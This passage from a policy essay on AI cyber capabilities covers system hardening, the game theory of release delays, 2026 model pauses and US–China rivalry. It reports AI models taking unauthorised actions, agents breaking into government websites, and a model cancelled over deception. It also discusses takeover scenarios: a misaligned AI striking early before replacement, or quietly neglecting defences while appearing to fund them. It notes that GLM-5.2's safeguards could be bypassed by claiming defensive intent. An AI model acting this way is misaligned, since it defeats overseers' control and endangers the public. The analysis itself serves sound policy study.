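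Yudkowsky's observation fits much of the record on hardening, including Equifax's neglected server. Learning from a first disaster works fairly well for stolen passwords, because the victims survive to improve their defences, but it would not work for a pandemic designed to kill everyone.

For biology, Buterin proposes cleaner indoor air, immediate testing and stronger immune defences. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, isolating infected people promptly by three, and better immunity by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. That is true only near the top of the range, because one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold reduction would still leave more than one new infection per case. The factors are also his own rough guesses, and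 the equipment would have to be installed in a very large number of buildings.

Defending against physical attack may be harder still. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that it is easier to set off explosions than to stop them. Buterin does not expect a clean human victory in such a conflict. He hopes instead that an AI in a powerful position would not attack if its plan had a high probability of partly failing.

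The argument then shifts from security to who develops the defences. Buterin's defences require that the leading AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot immediately hack it, and does not control what people read and hear. In the LessWrong discussion, abramdemski replied that all the best AIs in the scenario are on the same side and would develop the defences, so they could fail to build whatever would stop them, or build a poor version. Tom Davidson suggested having people draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defensive projects to see what the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead to action, because the AI could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered.

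Kokotajlo feared that well-behaved AIs six months behind the leader would lose. But Davidson thought that six months might not matter much, because both a takeover and the defences against it would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

The pessimists have the stronger argument if every leading AI is misaligned, because hardening needs at least one capable and trustworthy AI to help, while Buterin has the stronger argument if several strong AIs exist and some are trustworthy. Repairing browsers can't determine which of these situations arises. Hardening is therefore not enough on its own, but that is no reason to do less of it.

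### What would change minds

Some of the pessimists accept this. Kokotajlo would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt wolves when both are possible, but thinks that sometimes armor isn't an option. He notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Buterin thinks slowing the arrival of superintelligence would still help, because it would give people more time to prepare.

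*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (The Guardian, 2026) predicts that AI will find loopholes in many systems of rules as well as in software, and says adapting "will be hard, but we don't have any choice". Hardening might matter most against AIs that are dangerous but not yet overwhelming. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a misaligned model which expects its developer to replace it within months might act early, even with only a small chance of success. Good defences could defeat such an attempt, and the failure would warn everyone else.

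Evidence of whether hardening works should appear in software first. The pessimists' third claim looks weaker if each new model, given the same search budget, finds fewer serious flaws in code that earlier models have already scanned, and stronger if the number stays level for several generations. The share of reported flaws that maintainers repair before attackers can use them matters just as much, and the calculation above gives a rough threshold of one half. Optimists should also reconsider if models begin to defeat fully hardened targets, which Irregular had not seen GPT-6 Astra do, or get past alert security teams without setting off alarms. A break in a cryptographic scheme that people already rely on would weaken the optimists' case more than the HAWK result did.

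Even a flawless browser would not persuade those who think hardening is not enough. Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an explosion in AI capabilities, and if at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks, so the companies are close enough for now. But given the break-ins during testing, there is little sign that any of them has a trustworthy AI.

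## Commercial pressure to release

A developer can release its model even when it believes that everyone would be safer if it waited. Waiting means giving up revenue that a rival may collect instead, while most of the harm from an early release falls on other people.

### Two developers and one market

Suppose two firms have equally capable models, and each must decide whether to release now or wait until defenders have made their repairs. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that being first on the market is worth $10 billion. A firm that releases alone earns all of it, and a firm that waits while the other releases earns nothing. If both release now, they earn $5 billion each. If both wait, they release together later and earn $4 billion each, because the delay costs each of them $1 billion.

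An early release does $40 billion of harm, whether one firm releases or both, because attackers need only one model. Each firm bears $2 billion of that, for example through break-ins at its own offices, and the public bears the rest. The payoffs in billions of dollars are:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 4, B 4 | A −2, B 8 |
| A releases | A 8, B −2 | A 3, B 3 |

If B waits, A gets $8 billion by releasing and $4 billion by waiting. If B releases, A gets $3 billion by releasing and loses $2 billion by waiting. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get $3 billion each, although if both had waited, they would have got $4 billion each and saved the public $36 billion.

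Waiting is stable only if neither firm gains by releasing alone. If each firm bears *c* billion of the harm, a firm that releases alone gets 10 − *c*, so it will keep waiting only if *c* is more than 6. If *c* is 7, for example, releasing alone earns 3 instead of 4. But once B has released, the harm is done, and A loses 7 by waiting and only 2 by releasing. Both firms waiting and both firms releasing are therefore stable, a situation called a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

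Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to hold back too.

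That reasoning applies less well to cyberattacks. A company's owners and staff would die in an extinction, but the company loses very little when criminals shut down a hospital. Competition to release Mythos-class models is therefore probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also accepts that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless of what the others do.

Firms compete again with each new model, which makes waiting easier to sustain. Suppose each firm waits as long as the other does, and both release early in every round after either one releases early. In the original game, the first firm to release early earns 8 once and 3 in each later round, instead of 4 every time. If a firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, waiting is at least as good when 4 ÷ (1 − *d*) is at least 8 + 3*d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which requires *d* to be at least 0.8. A firm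 that launches a model every few months might well value later rounds that highly, but a firm that expects to win the market permanently with this model would not.

### Liability and shared rules

Liability makes a firm that releases pay for harm to others. Suppose courts in the original game award *L* billion in damages, which the firms split if both release. A firm that releases alone then gets 8 − *L*, so waiting is stable if *L* is more than 4, which is a tenth of the harm. If *L* is more than 10, a quarter of the harm, a firm does better by waiting even after its rival has released.

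Courts might struggle to recover even a tenth, because investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that standard, a company that released a model with good safeguards would probably owe nothing to a hospital that had not patched its servers. This kind of liability pushes developers to improve their safeguards, but gives them little reason to delay a release until the hospital has patched.

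A shared rule is simpler. Suppose a regulator fines each firm $6 billion for releasing early. If the rival waits, a firm now earns $2 billion by releasing and $4 billion by waiting. If the rival releases, the firm loses $3 billion by releasing and $2 billion by waiting. Waiting is better in both cases, so neither firm pays the fine, and each earns $4 billion instead of the $3 billion it would earn without the rule. A purely selfish firm could therefore sincerely ask for such a rule while planning to release early without one. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because solving coordination problems between private companies is a standard job of government.

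A rule works only if outsiders can tell when someone breaks it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on training based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models with lower perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but think developers could game it. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text poorly. They think perplexity is still harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, because it is a number.

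### How much delay a lead can buy

The two firms in the game were evenly matched, but a firm with a lead can wait for a while before anyone is able to take its place. Carlsmith calls waiting like this "burning a lead", as opposed to dropping out of the race.

Suppose A is ready six months before B. A firm selling alone earns $1 billion a month. Once both are selling, they share that amount, and whichever released first keeps 70% because customers dislike switching. Over 30 months, A would earn:

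| A's choice | Earnings if first firm keeps 70% | Earnings if customers split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | $22.8 billion | $18 billion |
| Wait five months | $17.8 billion | $13 billion |
| Wait seven months | $6.9 billion | $11.5 billion |

Waiting five months costs A $5 billion in lost sales but leaves its position afterwards unchanged. Waiting seven months costs almost $16 billion if customers are loyal, because B gets them first, but only $6.5 billion if they switch freely. A leader that delays within its lead therefore loses only revenue, while the cost of a longer delay depends mostly on how hard it is to win customers back.

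*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches a similar result for safety precautions. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

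In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to win. With a lead of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 75% if enmity is 1 and 50% if it is 0.5. If enmity is 0.25, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

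The paper's main result is that disaster can become more likely when teams are hostile to each other or when more teams join the race, especially if cutting corners matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's progress, because teams that see they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety will decide the race.

Software releases fit this model only loosely. A company survives most of the harm its release does to others, so it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the paper. But it also has less reason to race, because coming second doesn't put it out of business. The finding about information does seem relevant in 2026, when public rankings show within days how far apart the companies are.

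### What developers delayed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or training several times during the year:

| Developer | What it delayed | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models | February to June | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Unauthorised actions by its models |
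| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | From September, with no fixed end | Agents that exceeded their instructions |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deception and unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below the required standard |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of a frontier model | Unspecified | Further testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
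| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security of the model weights, and alignment |

All of these delays were for safeguards, alignment or the developer's own security, and neither company was waiting for outsiders to repair their own systems. The pretraining delay comes closest to a hardening condition because model weights are among the systems most worth securing, but these weights belong to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a head start for defenders, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available, but it sets no required level of security.

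The game helps explain the pattern. A company can finish its own classifiers sooner by assigning more people to them, so it has some control over its release date. If it waited for water utilities to patch their controllers, the date would depend on thousands of organisations it doesn't control, while its rivals kept selling.

The delay of Mythos-class models is the best test of what a leading developer will give up. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had such models in February and offered them only to a small group of cyber defence partners until June. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so for the last 47 days of the delay customers could buy a rival that was about as good on many tests. The delay therefore lasted somewhat longer than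 Anthropic's lead in the general market. The loss can't have been crippling. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports.

Defenders could have gotten more from those four months. If the partners first received the model around the April announcement, Anthropic had the model for about two months before anyone outside the company could use it to repair anything.

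### Amodei's essay of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three delays at Anthropic in the autumn, the last three in the table. Only the delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about this delay, which says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in general releases, while Ortutay reports a delay in training.

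Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company could lose several weeks on one product without losing much ground in research.

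Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants rivals to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's, as Anthropic has begun to do. He also wants a law with five elements:

- Developers assess the risks of each new frontier model, including before internal use.
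- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.
- Government or industry slows the frontier when safety falls behind.

Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. For the last element, Johnson reports that Amodei would consider limiting the computing power used for AI research but prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. All five elements concern what developers do with their own models, so none is a hardening condition.

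Amodei's broader strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible and competition makes others copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game's terms, this raises the payoff from waiting. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy a poor trade-off, because rivals copy the race towards superintelligence as well as the safety practices. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low.

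### OpenAI's cancelled model and Google's four launches

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more persistent at completing tasks than its predecessor, but also more prone to deception and to going beyond what it was supposed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

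OpenAI lost less from the cancellation than it might have. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two cheaper models the week before, so it had new products to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, perhaps two to six weeks after the planned date. Still, OpenAI did choose to give up a finished improvement. Jackson gives it credit for that, but objects that a private company should not make such a decision.

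OpenAI also requires safeguards for cyber skills. Its *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards before release because it was rated Critical. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Google was releasing models quickly in the same weeks. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would launch three or more models while a rival paused for six weeks. Frequent launches don't prove that Google was careless, since smaller steps can be easier to test and can expose the public to new capabilities more gradually. But they leave a developer little lead to give up by pausing. Another Google model, Gemini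 4 Carbon, topped Artificial Analysis' ranking on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. Three weeks later, Neon ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also proposes shared safety standards. Leaders of both companies thus say they want common restraint, but firms would say so in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. How they act when a rival launches first is better evidence of which situation they are in.

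### Restraint as marketing

Sceptics suspect that holding a model back is a way to sell it. Calling a model too dangerous for the public advertises how powerful it is. Restricted access can also bring in money, as Glasswing was eventually meant to do.

The timing of Anthropic's announcements has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown on 4 June, days after it reportedly filed for an IPO at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company announced its pretraining delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished one round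 of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage.

The share price is weak evidence. Nolan also reports that weekend's rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have excited investors more than the delay did. One morning's trading also can't show why a company made a decision weeks earlier.

Other facts count against the marketing theory. In April the computer scientist David Bau (2026) pointed out in *Dario's weird race to the top* that Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview while it had fast-growing revenue from coding agents and a fierce competitor in OpenAI. In November the company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, which a pure publicity exercise would not require. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following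 rogue agent hacks*, reports that the summer pause followed unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception. Neither story makes a product more attractive to a cautious business.

The motives for waiting are probably mixed, but that may not affect whether the wait lasts. If customers, recruits and investors reward restraint, a selfish company gives up less by waiting and will wait longer. But companies get more publicity from short, visible delays that end with a product people can buy. Publicity would do little to help a company in the third year of a delay, still waiting for water utilities to replace their controllers. Bau expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press Anthropic to end even the April pause quickly, and Anthropic now has public shareholders.

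## Rivalry between states

A regulator could fine every American developer that released too early, but it couldn't fine Z.ai or Moonshot AI in Beijing. That limit is the basis of the geopolitical objection to delay, which has three premises:

1. A delay at home does not bind developers in rival countries.
2. A rival's model will reach attackers anyway, so the delay protects nobody for long.
3. Lost time costs the country that waits economic and military advantage.

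If all three hold, a country pays for a delay and gets little security in return.

### Who makes the argument

US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports both remarks. Trump had softened a little by November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China.

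The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same month that American laboratories must keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz told a congressional hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. By December 2026 lawmakers were considering stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

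Industry is divided. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a September essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". But he also called for a slowdown in that essay, so he fears losing the lead and still wants to use part of it for safety. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this undercuts the usual claim that companies can't leave the race.

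### What a delay costs

Most of these statements are about who builds the strongest model, while the hardening proposals deal with who may use a model once it exists. Under vetted access, a developer can keep training the next model while the armed forces and intelligence agencies use the current one, so delaying general release puts a state at little military disadvantage.

Delay has an economic cost, because ordinary businesses have to wait and the developer loses revenue that would have paid for more research. A country could probably absorb a two-month delay easily, but a three-year delay would leave its companies working with old models while competitors abroad used better ones. The objection is therefore much stronger against waiting until systems are hardened than against giving defenders a few months of early access.

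Delaying a model's public release can even protect a country's lead, because rivals can query a public model, collect its answers and train on them. Just Security reports that Anthropic found three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such accounts are hard to spot because they averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer might easily reach. Rivals have far fewer opportunities to collect answers when a model is open only to a few hundred vetted organisations.

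### If attackers get a model anyway

Attackers pick up rivals' models quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Sometimes a user only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect a company from attack. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that much of the AI-written malware seen so far wasn't very good.

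But "anyway" leaves out the timing. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, and defenders can make repairs in the meantime.

Hardening is also worthwhile whatever the rival does. For example, a water utility that spends $1 million on disconnecting its controllers might cut its expected losses by $5 million if attackers have a Mythos-class model and by $1.5 million if they have only older ones. In both cases, the savings would exceed the spending. Withholding a model, however, is not guaranteed to help once a rival publishes an equally good one. The second premise is therefore a good argument against a long wait, but it makes hardening more urgent.

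State hackers are another reason not to wait for rivals. In August the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, and the FBI warned that QTFY, a China-linked group, was targeting military and critical infrastructure. Such a group may not need an American model or a publicly available Chinese one. The Chinese company 360 Technology said in June that it had built its own version of Mythos.

### Z.ai's two weeks

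A useful test of the first premise came in August, when Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, though no treaty or American rule required it to. Z.ai wrote in its description of the model that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. During the delay, the company tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

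The delay applied only to GLM-5.3's weights. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service and coding products, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. Z.ai set the length of the delay in advance and did not make publication depend on any repairs.

The company counted 2,436 flaws that GLM models and Chinese security teams had found in 269 projects. On average, the flaws had been in the code for 26.6 years. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity, while SemiAnalysis reports that 1,097 were medium to high. Either way, two weeks was far too short, because an open-source maintainer takes about that long on average to write a patch, which leaves no time for anyone to install it.

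Z.ai published the weights around 28 August. By 6 September the download page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, a figure that may count the same user more than once. Other people had already posted 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and three retrained ones. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had warned during the delay that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

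Z.ai's 14-day wait shows that a developer in a rival country can choose to hold back, which weakens the claim that restraint in one country is never matched in another. But the wait was much shorter than the nine weeks for which Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public after announcing Mythos Preview. A government planning a delay of several months could not have counted on Z.ai to match it.

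### Attempts to lengthen the lead

The same Z.ai page suggests that American companies still had a lead they could use. On ExploitGym, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. The US government has tried to protect that lead by making it harder for Chinese developers to copy American models and rent American chips.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of this kind of copying, known as distillation, in an advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the firms, including Z.ai and Moonshot, had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the firms' strategy, "not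 merely a supplement".

Beijing called the accusation "groundless". Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely for hacking skill, since distillation probably works less well for exploits.

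Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The effect of the September advisory depends on how well American developers find and block the accounts used for copying, since the advisory did not itself stop any.

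A US rule in force since 19 November requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that US licence requirements already covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent advanced chips in someone else's data centre abroad.

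The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Suppose a Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier when it comes out. Just before the next one, it will be eight months behind if releases are six months apart, and 14 months behind if they are a year apart. The lead over China as a whole would grow by less, since other Chinese developers would release models in between.

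That could give defenders a much longer head start with future models, though GLM-5.3 would remain available. The effect may fade. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", but he also says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, as they try to develop their own. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the fragile détente between the two countries. The curbs may therefore give Washington more time for hardening but make China less willing to cooperate on it.

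### Talks with Beijing

Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but objects to measures that would keep it from catching up. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI development that is "always under human control". *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Such statements are easy to make, and China's leading laboratories have continued to publish the weights of powerful models. Still, the statements suggest that Chinese officials see risks beyond losing the race.

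The talks have moved slowly towards practical matters:

| 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| 20 September | Bessent meets Vice-Premier He Lifeng; the US proposes a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security |
| 26 September | Both governments confirm an incident channel and further talks |
| 10 November | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release |
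| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree that humans must be involved in major military decisions |

Before the talks, the US had also suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. None of these announcements includes a rule on when a developer may release a model or how secure anyone's systems must be first. The planned exchange on testing comes closest, but it concerns the models rather than the security of those systems.

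The incident channel could still be useful. If test agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the channel doesn't require trust, only that both sides acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". Earlier direct lines have not always worked, however. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the arrangement leaves out companies, which will go on competing.

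Shared software gives the two countries a better reason to cooperate than any of these promises do. Both countries' servers run Linux and PHP, so an attacker using either country's models could hurt hospitals in the other. Some of the flaws Z.ai reported were in the Linux kernel, where a repair protects both countries. Such repairs can be made through ordinary coordinated disclosure, without a treaty, as long as whoever finds a flaw is willing to report it.

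### The flaws that governments keep

Governments sometimes don't want software flaws fixed, because intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to spy on other states and police use them to get into suspects' phones. Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects a government's own citizens, but also the people that government wants to watch.

The United States weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds or acquires a flaw unknown to the maker and the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day, and those with an interest have five working days to object. If they can't agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the departments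 of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Department of Defense.

Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and whether owners would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military work, and also considers relations with companies and other governments. When the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. When the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. One gap is that an agreement with a private company or a foreign partner can prevent disclosure.

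The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including 10 that agencies had first submitted in earlier years. The government did not say how many flaws it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually discloses them.

Keeping even one software flaw secret can lead to great harm. The NSA used a Windows flaw for years before hackers stole its exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many machines still lacked it, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both used the exploit to spread.

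Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, traced how the ministry shares these reports with bodies that include part of China's main civilian intelligence service. A company that reports a flaw promptly may therefore alert Chinese intelligence to it before fixing it.

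AI makes it harder for spy agencies to keep their stockpiled software flaws secret. At the rate in the RAND study, others discover about 5.7% of these flaws a year, so roughly 75 of 100 would still be secret after five years. If widespread scanning raised the rate to 50%, only about three would. Each flaw would then be less useful to the agency holding it, and keeping it secret would be more dangerous for everyone else. But agencies can also use AI to replace lost flaws faster, so AI won't necessarily lead them to disclose more.

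States therefore probably don't want everything hardened, though each has good reason to harden its own essential services. Disconnecting an American water controller from the internet, or giving a hospital offline backups, doesn't make American spies' work any harder. The conflict arises over shared software, where the open-source backlog is also worst. A government that decides when software is secure enough for release would have a conflict of interest if its own agencies were still exploiting flaws in that software.

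### Access for allies

Vetted access also means deciding which other countries to include. Britain ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and its banks got early access, while many banks elsewhere had to wait.

Including allies in the hardening effort would help protect the United States itself, because cyberattacks that start abroad can spread to American companies. NotPetya began with a compromised update to Ukrainian tax software and spread to companies around the world, including Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. To limit the risk of leaks, developers could reserve direct access to their models for a few national cyber agencies and give most other allied organisations only scan results and patches.

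Countries that get neither may turn to China, which has made openness part of its diplomacy. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". For a bank in such a country, a downloadable Chinese model may be the best defensive tool available, and no foreign government can switch it off. Even allies can't be sure of keeping access to American models, as Washington showed when it temporarily cut off Claude Fable 5 in June.

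## Deciding when systems are hardened enough

The US government let Claude Fable 5 return in June after Anthropic improved the model's safeguards. Nobody had to show that browsers or hospitals had become more secure. A government that wanted to hold a model back until such systems were more secure would need a test of their security and someone to apply it.

### Three ways to end a wait

A wait can end on a fixed date, when outside systems reach a milestone, or when the model's safeguards are good enough.

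| Exit condition | Who can bring the end closer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Nobody | It ends even if nobody has repaired anything |
| Milestone in outside systems | Thousands of owners and maintainers | They may never reach it |
| Adequate safeguards | The developer | The flaws remain, and someone may get past the safeguards |

A fixed period is the easiest to enforce, but bargaining tends to set its length. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which developers of models with advanced cyber skills would give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials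 wanted 14. All three periods are shorter than the 101 days estimated earlier for writing and installing a patch.

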